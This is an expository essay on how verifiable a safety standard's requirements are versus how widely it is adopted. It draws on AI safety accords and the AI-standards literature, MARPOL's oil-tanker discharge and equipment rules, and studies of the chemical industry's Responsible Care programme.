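# Verifiable criteria and practical adoption in safety standards

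## What a standard can demand and how its effect is measured

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product, a plant or an organisation must meet to count as acceptably safe. Governments write some standards and give them the force of law. Trade associations, professional bodies and international standards organisations write many more, which firms adopt by choice, because customers expect it, or because a law refers to them. Whoever writes a standard must decide how specific its requirements should be. If outsiders can check a requirement, the public has some reason to believe a firm that says it complies, but firms may refuse to sign up. Most of an industry may adopt a looser requirement without changing much of what it does. This choice has come up in oil shipping, chemicals, computer security and car-making, and now in artificial intelligence.

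In September 2026 six American technology companies signed an AI safety accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with standards for the controls to follow in January. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but what the auditor will look for depends on the control standards. Those standards could require a company to run a particular evaluation (a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) before each release and show the auditor the result, or they could require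 "appropriate" controls and leave each company to decide what that means. All six companies could probably accept the second wording, but two auditors could read the same files and disagree about whether a company had met it. Only the first is a verifiable criterion, meaning a requirement that an outsider can use evidence to check, and on which other competent checkers would reach the same answer.

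### Kinds of requirement

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they address. An equipment requirement addresses what the firm does by prescribing a device or design, such as a guard on a saw. A performance requirement addresses the result. It might limit workers' exposure to a chemical, for instance, but let the firm choose how to meet the limit. A management-system standard addresses planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write down how it will control them and keep records, but it chooses the controls. Coglianese and Lazer call such procedures management-based regulation when a government imposes them.

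The main example is food. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant lists the hazards at every step of production and finds the points where it can remove or reduce each one. The plant, rather than the department, sets a limit for each point, monitors the point, and records what it did when a reading exceeded the limit.

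Coglianese and Lazer argue that two conditions determine which kind of rule suits a problem. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, a performance requirement works and lets firms find the least expensive way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can simply specify the right equipment. Management-based rules are most useful where neither condition holds, but Coglianese and Lazer concede that in those cases it is also hard for an official to say what good management is. Governments therefore tend to use management-based rules where checking is hardest.

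In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI tools differ too much in design and use, and change too fast, for fixed design rules or one uniform test, though they allow that an AI-assisted car brake could be tested in the same way as any other brake. The problem is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time they are developed, because people use them for so many purposes. Some developers of these models publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do about them. Such a framework resembles a management plan, except that the developer also decides what it must contain.

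Planning rules vary in how definite they are. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies for using less of them, but does not require firms to carry out the resulting plans. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on chemical accidents is more definite. It lists the situations that written operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. An inspector can check a firm's instructions against that list, but such specific requirements leave firms less flexibility, which was the reason for choosing a planning rule.

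### Ways of checking

Under self-declaration, a firm states that it meets the standard. In a customer audit, a buyer examines its supplier and can take its business elsewhere. In third-party certification, an independent body examines the firm or product and attests that it meets the standard. In a government inspection, an official examines the firm or product, and violations can usually lead to legal penalties.

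A certifier is not fully independent when the firm it audits chooses and pays it. Coglianese and Lazer expect such certifiers to be at least marginally more lenient than government inspectors, so the regulator has to oversee the certifier as well as the firm. They also see advantages. Certifiers can specialise in one type of plant, and where audits are optional, the regulator can treat a firm's refusal as a hint about where to send its own inspectors.

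Government inspectors have no client to please, but there are few of them. In the early years of the food-planning rules, the US Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor once a year and looked at only one product line. That line was not running during about half of the visits, so the inspector could only read paperwork. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors continuously in the meat plants it regulated. They could judge whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

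Requirements also differ in how easily an inspector can verify them. One visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration, but not that workers clean the cutting surfaces every day, since a plant may clean them only while someone is watching.

### Four properties of a requirement

People who call a standard "strong" may mean several things. Stringency is how much a requirement demands, whether or not anyone can check it. Checkability is whether outsiders can establish that a firm has met the requirement. Validity is how well compliance tracks the risk the requirement is meant to reduce. Cost includes the expense of complying and of proving compliance.

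A hypothetical standard for warehouses that store lithium batteries could require the operator to "remove every foreseeable cause of fire." That is extremely strict, but no inspector could confirm compliance, because inspectors would disagree about what was foreseeable. Requiring a working smoke detector in every storage room demands little and is easy to check. A requirement can also be both strict and checkable. A limit of 100 kilograms of batteries per room would be a heavy burden for a large warehouse, and an inspector would need only a scale to check it. Requiring every employee to sign the fire-safety booklet is easy to meet and check, but it probably has almost no effect on whether the building burns. Setting fire to a fully loaded rack while an engineer observes would be far more informative, but it would destroy the rack, and a small operator might stay out of the scheme for that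 reason alone.

### Counting the reduction in risk

A simple product brings these properties together:

risk reduction = adoption × compliance × effect per complier

Adoption is the share of the risky activity whose operators have taken on the standard, by choice or by law. The unit is activity rather than firms, so a company that stores half of a country's batteries counts for half. Compliance is the share of adopters who do what the standard says, weighted in the same way. The effect is the proportion by which compliance cuts an operator's risk, compared with what that operator would have done anyway. Stringency and validity mostly act through the effect, checking through compliance, and cost through adoption. With invented figures:

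| Standard | Adoption | Compliance | Effect per complier | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 95% | 60% | 11.4% |
| Loose, little checking | 90% | 40% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Loose, better checking | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |

The strict standard has a larger effect than the unchecked loose one, despite having less than a quarter of its coverage. With better checking, the loose standard has the larger effect once its compliance passes about 63%. Checks may drive firms away, but because checking doubles compliance in this example, it still increases the loose standard's effect unless more than half of the covered activity leaves. To stay ahead of the strict standard, the loose one must still cover about 71% of all activity. The strict standard's adoption would need to rise only from 20% to a little over 25% for its effect to exceed the checked loose standard's 14.4%.

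The product omits several effects. Business can move to firms outside the standard. If a quarter of the activity under the strict standard goes to cheaper competitors, adoption drops to 15% and the reduction to under 9%. Firms can also learn to satisfy a criterion without lowering the risk, so recorded compliance stays at 95% while the effect shrinks. The figures also describe a single moment, and a standard's effect can change. Standard-setters may tighten a loose standard once firms have joined, whereas an equipment requirement can lose value over time because firms that must install one device have little reason to look for a better one.

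### Checkability first or adoption first

The argument for checkable standards is that if outsiders cannot tell which firms comply, a firm that signs and does nothing gets the same public credit as one that spends money on safety, at lower cost. The honest firm then has less reason to keep spending. Pollution reporting offers some evidence of this. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite work by Kim and Lyon on greenhouse gas cuts that companies voluntarily reported to the US government. The reports had a strategic bias, and the cuts may have been no more than greenwash.

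In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage also warns that when AI developers make claims too vague to verify, their competitors grow suspicious, which pushes everyone to cut corners. Brundage wants detailed standards, incentives to follow them and evidence that developers do. The evidence would come from published information, outside assessors and protected whistleblowers. Brundage would prefer a US federal law that fines violators. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, also wants enforceable standards, arguing that companies follow voluntary practices inconsistently. Meta disclosed the training data of its first LLaMA model in the model card (a summary sheet about a model) but did not do so for Llama 2. This is good evidence that firms choose what to disclose, but it doesn't show how well a compulsory rule would have worked.

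*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for voluntary consensus standards, which companies, researchers and civil society groups negotiate in open bodies and firms may adopt or ignore. If a government mandates the wrong specification, everyone has to follow it. Voluntary standards can compete, as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi once did for connecting devices to local networks, and the better one can win. Developers of medical AI can write their own rules if the general ones fit badly, and firms in different countries can adopt the same standard without a treaty. Mueller and Yoo call this approach "second-best" and compare it with existing regulation rather than an ideal regulator. Voluntary practices can also become mandatory later. Gupta points out that social media companies set up complaint procedures voluntarily before the European Union and India required them.

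Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, cost money and bring a firm no immediate benefit. They rely on outside pressure to supply the incentive: regulators may step in if voluntary efforts fail, courts may treat adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, and the government can punish firms that falsely claim to follow one. All of this pressure depends on somebody finding out what the firm did. The threat of regulation also has to be credible. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes governments shifting from preventing harm towards promoting growth, and reports that Australia dropped its proposal for mandatory AI guardrails.

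Mueller and Yoo want standards that turn broad principles into measures outsiders can objectively assess, and Yoo counts transparent validation methods among the parts of a good AI standard. Neither camp defends vague standards. They disagree mostly about whether and when standards should be mandatory, and in particular about whether anyone yet knows enough about AI to write a criterion that should be legally binding.

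### Why the effect is hard to measure

Adoption is fairly easy to count. A standard's effect is harder to measure because nobody observed what the adopters would have done without it. The usual problem is a selection effect, where a difference between adopters and others that existed before adoption can be mistaken for the standard's effect. If the most careful battery warehouses join a scheme because joining is easy for them, their low fire rate will appear to be a result of the scheme. Selection can also make a useful standard look harmful, if firms with bad records join to placate a regulator.

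To measure a voluntary standard's effect, a researcher can follow participating plants over time and compare them with similar plants that did not join, provided that both groups report reliable data. Vidovic and Khanna studied 33/50, a voluntary EPA programme for cutting toxic releases, using the emissions figures that American plants must disclose by law whether or not they had joined.

When the law makes a standard compulsory, firms no longer choose whether to join, but evaluators still need to know what would have happened without the law. Massachusetts credited its toxics planning law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states without comparable programmes also beat the national average. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal workplace rule on chemical accidents dates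 only from 1992, halfway through that period. Better comparisons suggest that planning rules have some effect. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that plants under such rules cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, still doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on such strategies.

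The meat rules show that even compliance can be hard to measure. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, 44 had significant violations, in most cases an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet Salmonella on meat and poultry had fallen by roughly 10 to 60% from its earlier level, depending on the product. Other causes may explain part of the fall, and the 47 plants were under 1% of the total. A plant with gaps in its paperwork may well have still controlled its main hazards, which a yes-or-no measure of compliance would miss.

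A standard's effect is hardest to measure when the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose an industry averages one catastrophic accident every twenty years, accidents are independent, and a new standard halves the rate. The chance of a decade without an accident rises from about 61% to about 78%. An accident-free decade is the most likely outcome whether or not the standard works, so it is weak evidence that the standard works. Regulators therefore count things that happen more often, such as small leaks or contaminated samples. AI evaluations serve a similar purpose. A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge is available the same day, but how well such scores predict a catastrophe is uncertain because there have been too few catastrophes to compare them with.

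## Oil tankers: discharge limits and required equipment

Oil tankers allow an unusually close comparison of two kinds of requirement. Since 1983, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) has limited how much waste oil tankers may discharge at sea and required them to carry equipment that reduces the waste. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared how well shipping firms obeyed the two rules.

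The waste came from routine work rather than accidents. After a tanker delivered its cargo, some oil still clung to the tank walls. The crew filled some tanks with seawater as ballast to keep the empty ship stable, and washed out the others with seawater. Before reaching the next loading port, the captain pumped the oily mixture overboard because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Mitchell's later teaching case, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), puts the residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tonnes from a cargo of 100,000 tonnes. The world's tankers discharged a million tonnes or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled but only about a quarter of oil pollution from all sources. The oil killed seabirds and washed up on beaches far from where ships had released it. Scientists disagreed about how much it harmed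 other marine life.

### Two rules for the same ships

MARPOL sets three limits on discharges. Within 50 miles of land, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, a ship may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the whole return voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which is just under 7 tonnes for a 100,000-tonne tanker. This total is by far the strictest limit, because at 60 litres per mile a captain could discharge all 400 tonnes in just under 8,000 miles.

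Crews could reduce their discharges without new equipment with a procedure called load on top, which Shell developed in the 1960s. They collected the dirty water in one tank, let the oil float to the surface, drained off the water beneath it and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. Shell's J. H. Kirby argued that any responsibly run ship could stay within the limits this way.

The equipment rule covers segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater and have their own pipes, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing sprays the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of seawater during unloading, so most of the residue is unloaded with the rest of the oil. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

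The required equipment was more expensive than the discharge limits. Mitchell's teaching case estimates that careful operation could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, whereas segregated ballast added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage. Crude oil washing paid for itself, saving about $9,000 a voyage. Other estimates of the cost of segregated ballast were much higher. Even its supporters expected it to raise the cost of carrying oil by 15%, which is hard to reconcile with $1,500 unless an entire voyage cost only $10,000. Still, segregated ballast lost money for the owner under every estimate.

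### Why governments agreed to the more expensive rule

Governments limited discharges before they required equipment. A 1954 treaty limited discharges near the coast to 100 parts of oil per million parts of water, and in 1962 governments extended that limit to new tankers everywhere at sea. Load on top normally left more oil in the water than this limit allowed. Oil companies expected governments to demand expensive equipment next, so they campaigned for limits that load on top could meet. Governments unanimously adopted the three present limits in 1969, which took effect in 1978. Oil companies particularly liked the limit on total discharges because it would force independent shipowners to save oil that belonged to the oil companies.

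By the early 1970s the US government doubted that discharge limits would work. Crews could easily break them, and catching violators took enormous effort. In a 1972 law, Congress threatened to require large tankers entering American ports to have both segregated ballast and double hulls, which protect against spills in accidents. The oil companies preferred an international rule to a purely American one. Many shipping countries accepted segregated ballast because they hoped to avoid the even more expensive hull requirement.

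The timing also made the rule easier to accept. The version that governments approved in 1973, by 30 votes to 7, covered only tankers of more than 70,000 tons built from 1980 onwards. Owners had recently bought many new ships, so most would not face the expense for years. France and Japan, which had shipbuilding industries to protect, still opposed it, as did several countries with many independent tanker owners.

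After a series of accidents in American waters, President Jimmy Carter proposed in 1977 that existing tankers should have segregated ballast too. Converting them would have cut their cargo capacity by about 15%. Greece, Norway and Sweden saw an advantage in this because it would create work for their idle ships, but most governments thought it too expensive. The oil industry proposed crude oil washing instead. *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, by Barker and Allsop of BP's shipping company, says that it shortened tank cleaning, prevented sludge from building up and preserved the cargo capacity of existing ships. A conference in 1978 accepted crude oil washing as an alternative for those ships.

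Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, attributes the stronger regime to a change of leadership. Britain, which led the early negotiations, had moderate influence and knew little about which rules would work. The United States, which led later, had far more power, cared more about the problem, and could learn from over fifteen years of failed policy.

### Who could check, and who wanted to

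The rules differed in who could discover a violation and who could act on it:

| Requirement | How someone could discover a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near land | A patrol sees a slick | Courts of the country that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile | A patrol measures or estimates a discharge far out at sea | Courts of the flag state, where the owner registered the ship |
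| 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | An inspector in a loading port finds completely clean tanks | Courts of the loading country or the flag state |
| Segregated ballast and crude oil washing | A shipyard, insurer, surveyor or port inspector looks at the ship | Insurers and certifiers could withhold papers; any port state could prosecute or detain |

Captains had to record their discharges in a book that port officials could read, but few would write down evidence against themselves. Patrols often found a slick with no ship nearby. Even when they found the ship, they usually struggled to prove that it had exceeded 60 litres per mile. They then had to send the evidence to the flag state, which the ship might rarely visit and which earned fees from owners who could easily register elsewhere.

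According to Mitchell's 1994 study, between 1983 and 1990 port and coastal states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected. Fewer than 15% of the cases they referred to flag states ended in a fine. The average fine never exceeded $7,000, so even if patrols had detected every illegal discharge, the expected fine would have been at most about $2,300.

The limit on total discharges should have solved much of this problem. If a tanker arrived to load with completely clean tanks, its crew had almost certainly dumped the residue, and an inspector could establish that in port. But the inspections had to take place in oil-exporting countries, most of which had little interest in preventing marine pollution. A port that inspected ships also risked losing business to a neighbour that did not. As a result, the limit had little effect, and an oil industry official told Mitchell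 in 1991 that there was no record of a single prosecution under it.

Under the equipment rule, the people who checked compliance had a motive to do so. To leave out segregated ballast, an owner needed a shipyard willing to build the ship that way, an insurer willing to cover it and a classification society willing to approve it. Classification societies are private bodies that survey ships and give insurers information for setting rates. They had reputations to protect, and because they already worked through long inspection checklists, checking a few more items added little work. Governments could also authorize them to issue the pollution prevention certificate that a tanker needed for international trade.

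Port inspectors in oil-importing countries, where the public cared more about clean beaches, could check the certificate and the equipment again. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year. All fourteen checked the certificates, although several of their governments had voted against segregated ballast. Between 1984 and 1990 the proportion of missing or inaccurate certificates in reports to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, fell from 9% to 1%.

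MARPOL also required port states to detain ships with false certificates or inadequate equipment, or to bar them from port. Under Singapore's *Prevention of Pollution of the Sea (Oil) Regulations 2006*, for example, a surveyor must keep a ship without a valid certificate from sailing until it no longer poses an unreasonable threat to the sea, although officials may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard. Detention cost an owner several thousand dollars a day and a forced refit could cost millions, and neither required a criminal conviction. No country in Mitchell's study detained ships for these violations until MARPOL took effect in 1983. Before then, detaining a foreign ship for lacking the equipment would have infringed the flag state's sovereignty.

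Inspectors also had fewer violations to look for under the equipment rules. A tanker making ten trips a year for thirty years could break the total discharge limit 300 times, but its owner could leave out the required equipment only once, when buying or refitting the ship.

### How well shipping firms complied

Mitchell compared the discharge limits with the equipment requirements, which applied to the same industry, under the same governments, over the same period. Both rules belonged to one treaty, so a difference in adoption could not explain a difference in compliance. The discharge limits were cheaper and governments had adopted them unanimously, so cost and politics both favoured them.

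Tankers nevertheless complied much better with the equipment rule. Using a register of large tankers in service at the end of 1991, Mitchell found the required equipment on 94% of those built before 1980 and 98% of those built later. Compliance was high among ships from all countries, including countries that had opposed the rule.

The evidence on discharges is weaker. Oil company surveys covered 1972 to 1977, ending just before the limit took legal effect, so they don't directly measure how many ships obeyed it. By the end of that period, independent tankers, two-thirds of the fleet, still discharged about thirty times the later limit, or 200 tonnes from a 100,000-tonne cargo. The oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit, or 20 tonnes. Mitchell infers from the trend that few ships obeyed the limit once it took effect, and cites later reports of slicks, dead seabirds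 and violations. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed in its studies that 50% of the fleet exceeded the total discharge limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989.

If those assumptions are roughly right, the gap between the two rules had narrowed considerably by the end of the 1980s. The equipment may explain part of the improvement, since a ship with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to dispose of. Mitchell's evidence therefore shows which rule had better compliance, but it can't be used to measure the difference precisely.

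Counting violations also hides how much the oil companies had improved. At 20 tonnes a voyage, their ships exceeded the limit but discharged 95% less than a ship that washed out all 400 tonnes. Rising oil prices are the most likely reason for the improvement. These ships cut their discharges fastest after the 1973 price increases, years before the limit became law. Independent owners had little reason to follow, because their customers paid them for the oil they loaded rather than the oil they delivered.

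Money also helps to explain the spread of crude oil washing. Where the treaty let owners of older ships choose, they fitted crude oil washing on 89% of the ships and segregated ballast on only 36%. Tankers built from 1980 to 1982 were not required to have crude oil washing, but 95% had it. If saving oil had been the only reason, owners would have used load on top, which was cheaper, and independent owners would have lagged behind again. Mitchell therefore attributes the spread partly to the treaty.

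Segregated ballast is much stronger evidence that the treaty changed what owners did, because it brought them no financial benefit. The main rival explanation is American power. The United States forced the rule onto the agenda, but it built less than 5% of new tankers, registered less than 7% of the fleet and bought less than 20% of the world's oil imports. Without a treaty, owners could have equipped just enough ships for the American trade. Japan had a larger share of all three and had opposed the rule.

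Mitchell argues that the equipment rule worked mainly by preventing violations, whereas the discharge limits relied on punishing them afterwards. If fear of punishment had been the main reason for compliance, some owners would probably have tested which ports enforced the rule, but there was no early wave of violations. Most owners seem to have concluded that without the equipment they could not get a ship built, classified and insured. They could also see that their competitors were paying for the same equipment, whereas an owner who obeyed the discharge limits had to assume that others were cheating.

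Mitchell accepts that the equipment may have cost more than the reduction in pollution was worth. The discharge limits might also have worked if every tanker had carried an independent observer, but that would have been very expensive.

### How far the pollution fell

Estimated discharges from tankers' cargo tanks fell from about a million tonnes a year in the early 1970s to 36,437 tonnes in 1999, a drop of about 96%. The 1999 figure comes from the National Academies' *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities*, part of a 2003 assessment. By then, 95% of the world's merchant vessels were under the authority of countries that had joined MARPOL.

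The National Academies calculated the 36,437 tonnes, rather than measuring them, from the size of the fleet, the amount of oil it carried and assumptions about how much each kind of ship discharged. They assumed that 99% of the largest tankers, 95% of medium-sized ones and 90% of the smallest complied with MARPOL. If every ship had complied, the total would have been 7,396 tonnes. Noncompliant ships made up about 8% of the tankers in the calculation but accounted for 81% of the oil. Doubling their number would raise the total to about 65,000 tonnes.

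The National Academies set most of its assumed compliance rates higher than those in a 1990 study for the International Maritime Organization, because port inspections had increased and new rules on training and ship management had encouraged more careful work. This reasoning is plausible, but the estimate cannot be evidence that better enforcement reduced discharges, because the calculation already assumes that it did.

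The non-compliant ships in this calculation are those whose monitoring equipment had failed or whose crews had bypassed it. MARPOL requires tankers to carry a device that continuously records the oil content of the water they discharge. On larger ships, an alarm should sound at 15 parts per million and the discharge should stop. A port inspector can confirm that the device is installed, but it is harder to confirm that the crew uses it at sea. Similarly, a car can pass a laboratory emissions test and then pollute more on the road.

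Segregated ballast depends much less on the crew. The National Academies assumed that a crude oil tanker with segregated ballast or a double hull would discharge 38 tonnes a year if its monitor was broken or bypassed. By their figures, a tanker that still carried ballast in its cargo tanks would discharge about 500 tonnes a year. The calculation assumes that crude oil washing has already removed most of the residue, so this second tanker would discharge only about 33 tonnes from a 100,000-tonne cargo, compared with 400 tonnes under the old practice.

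Under these assumptions, a large fall is plausible even if many crews cheated. If ten times as many ships were non-compliant, or about 80% of the fleet, the same method would give roughly 300,000 tonnes, still less than a third of the estimate for the early 1970s. This result depends on the equipment working about as well as the National Academies assumed.

GESAMP, a scientific group that advises UN agencies, gives a lower figure of about 19,000 tonnes a year from tanker cargoes in *Estimates of Oil Entering the Marine Environment from Sea-Based Activities* (2007). This figure is also a calculation, and GESAMP lacked data from the Middle East, West Africa and South-East Asia, among other regions. It advised readers to use its figures mainly to compare sources of pollution. It estimated that engine-room waste from all ships, mostly fuel sludge, put about 188,000 tonnes of oil into the sea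 each year, almost ten times as much as tanker cargoes. For that waste it assumed 86% compliance, the midpoint of a range that governments reported from port inspections.

Some of the decline in cargo discharges came from replacing old tankers with cleaner ones. By 1999, more than two-thirds of the fleet had segregated ballast or double hulls. This replacement was largely how the equipment rule took effect, because owners would have had no reason to buy ships with segregated ballast if MARPOL had not required it. Oil prices are a more independent explanation, since they had already led oil companies to cut their discharges before MARPOL and could have led to further cuts without it. But this incentive weakens when oil prices fall, while separate ballast tanks reduce discharges whatever the price. The equipment rule therefore probably accounts for a substantial share of the decline, but nobody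 can say how much without measured discharges.

Data on violations were still missing two decades later. The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022), which covers North American waters, assumed that all ships complied with the discharge rules and counted illegal discharges as spills. It warned that direct comparison with the 2003 discharge estimates would not be meaningful, because those had allowed for some non-compliance.

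## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Segregated ballast tanks spread because shipyards, insurers and port inspectors could all see whether a ship had them. Compliance with Responsible Care, which American chemical companies adopted in the late 1980s, was much harder to check. It is a management-system standard, and for more than fifteen years no independent body certified that companies followed it. Even so, the companies that took part produced most of the industry's output.

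### How the programme worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. The association made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

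The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and customers' use of the products. They required companies to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

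Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, so the association relied on embarrassment at meetings of executives. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear power industry's equivalent body had stronger means of enforcement. It twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

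Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not identify violations of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their exercise in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information. Most plants therefore failed on openness, one of the few requirements that an outsider could test, although a plant that refuses to answer a caller may still run its reactors safely.

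Adoption was much higher. In 2002 The Duke Chronicle reported that the roughly 100 participating companies accounted for about 80% of the industry's production. Associations in some 60 countries have set up versions of the programme. However, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Voluntary Codes*, note that many do not make it a condition of membership. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that offshore drilling companies copy the programme.

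### Pollution at member plants

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from its size and branch of the industry.

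Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. King and Lenox suggest these firms had the most to gain from its protection and advice, although members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, firms outside the programme increased their annual rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, but members increased theirs by only about 2.

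On a second measure, which tracks each firm's emissions relative to its sector, members again improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, so they caution against concluding that membership did harm. They also suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members and non-members would understate its benefit to the industry.

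In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identify two weaknesses in King and Lenox's work. Few firms joined or left the programme after 1990, so comparing the same firm inside and outside it provides little information. King and Lenox also estimated plant size partly from production figures that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

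In their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from firms' reasons for joining. A company decides for all its plants at once, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join, for example, Dow's Louisiana plant becomes a member too, even though nothing has changed there. They therefore used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether a plant would be a member. Their other predictors included whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

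An earlier draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership had no significant effect on pollution intensity, measured as toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised pollution intensity by 15.1% and total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel almost four years of reductions.

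The published estimate of 15.1% lies outside the draft's confidence interval, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of plants, measures and predictors. This makes it hard to be confident that membership made pollution 15% worse. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is much stronger, because two research teams using different methods found no overall reduction.

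Membership could increase pollution if companies used it as a substitute for cleaning up. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its programme. Members could receive both benefits without reducing their emissions.

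### Accidents at member plants

The results for accidents look much more favourable. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that member plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants each year and would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 69%.

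In the raw data, member plants had a higher accident rate than other plants, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year compared with 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's finding of a benefit therefore depends entirely on how they correct for the selection effect, since the firms that joined may have been more dangerous to begin with.

For this correction they use an instrument, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other influence on its accidents. Their instrument is the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic emissions. Federal law required plants to install strict controls on these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could keep the programme's promise to reduce pollution at little extra cost and gain publicity by joining. Firms with a high share did join more often. If they also had fewer accidents than otherwise similar firms, and the share has no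 other connection with accidents, membership is the likely reason.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran defend this last assumption on several grounds. Pollution controls burn or absorb gases before they leave the plant, whereas safety measures guard machinery or stop pressure from building up. Different federal agencies regulate the two. Cutting long-term exposure to toxic chemicals might make workers healthier, but usually too late to affect a count of sudden deaths and hospital admissions. These arguments are reasonable, but the share also depends on which chemicals a plant handles, and those chemicals could affect its risk of fires and leaks. The study controls for each plant's branch of industry and pollution intensity, but this only partly solves the problem.

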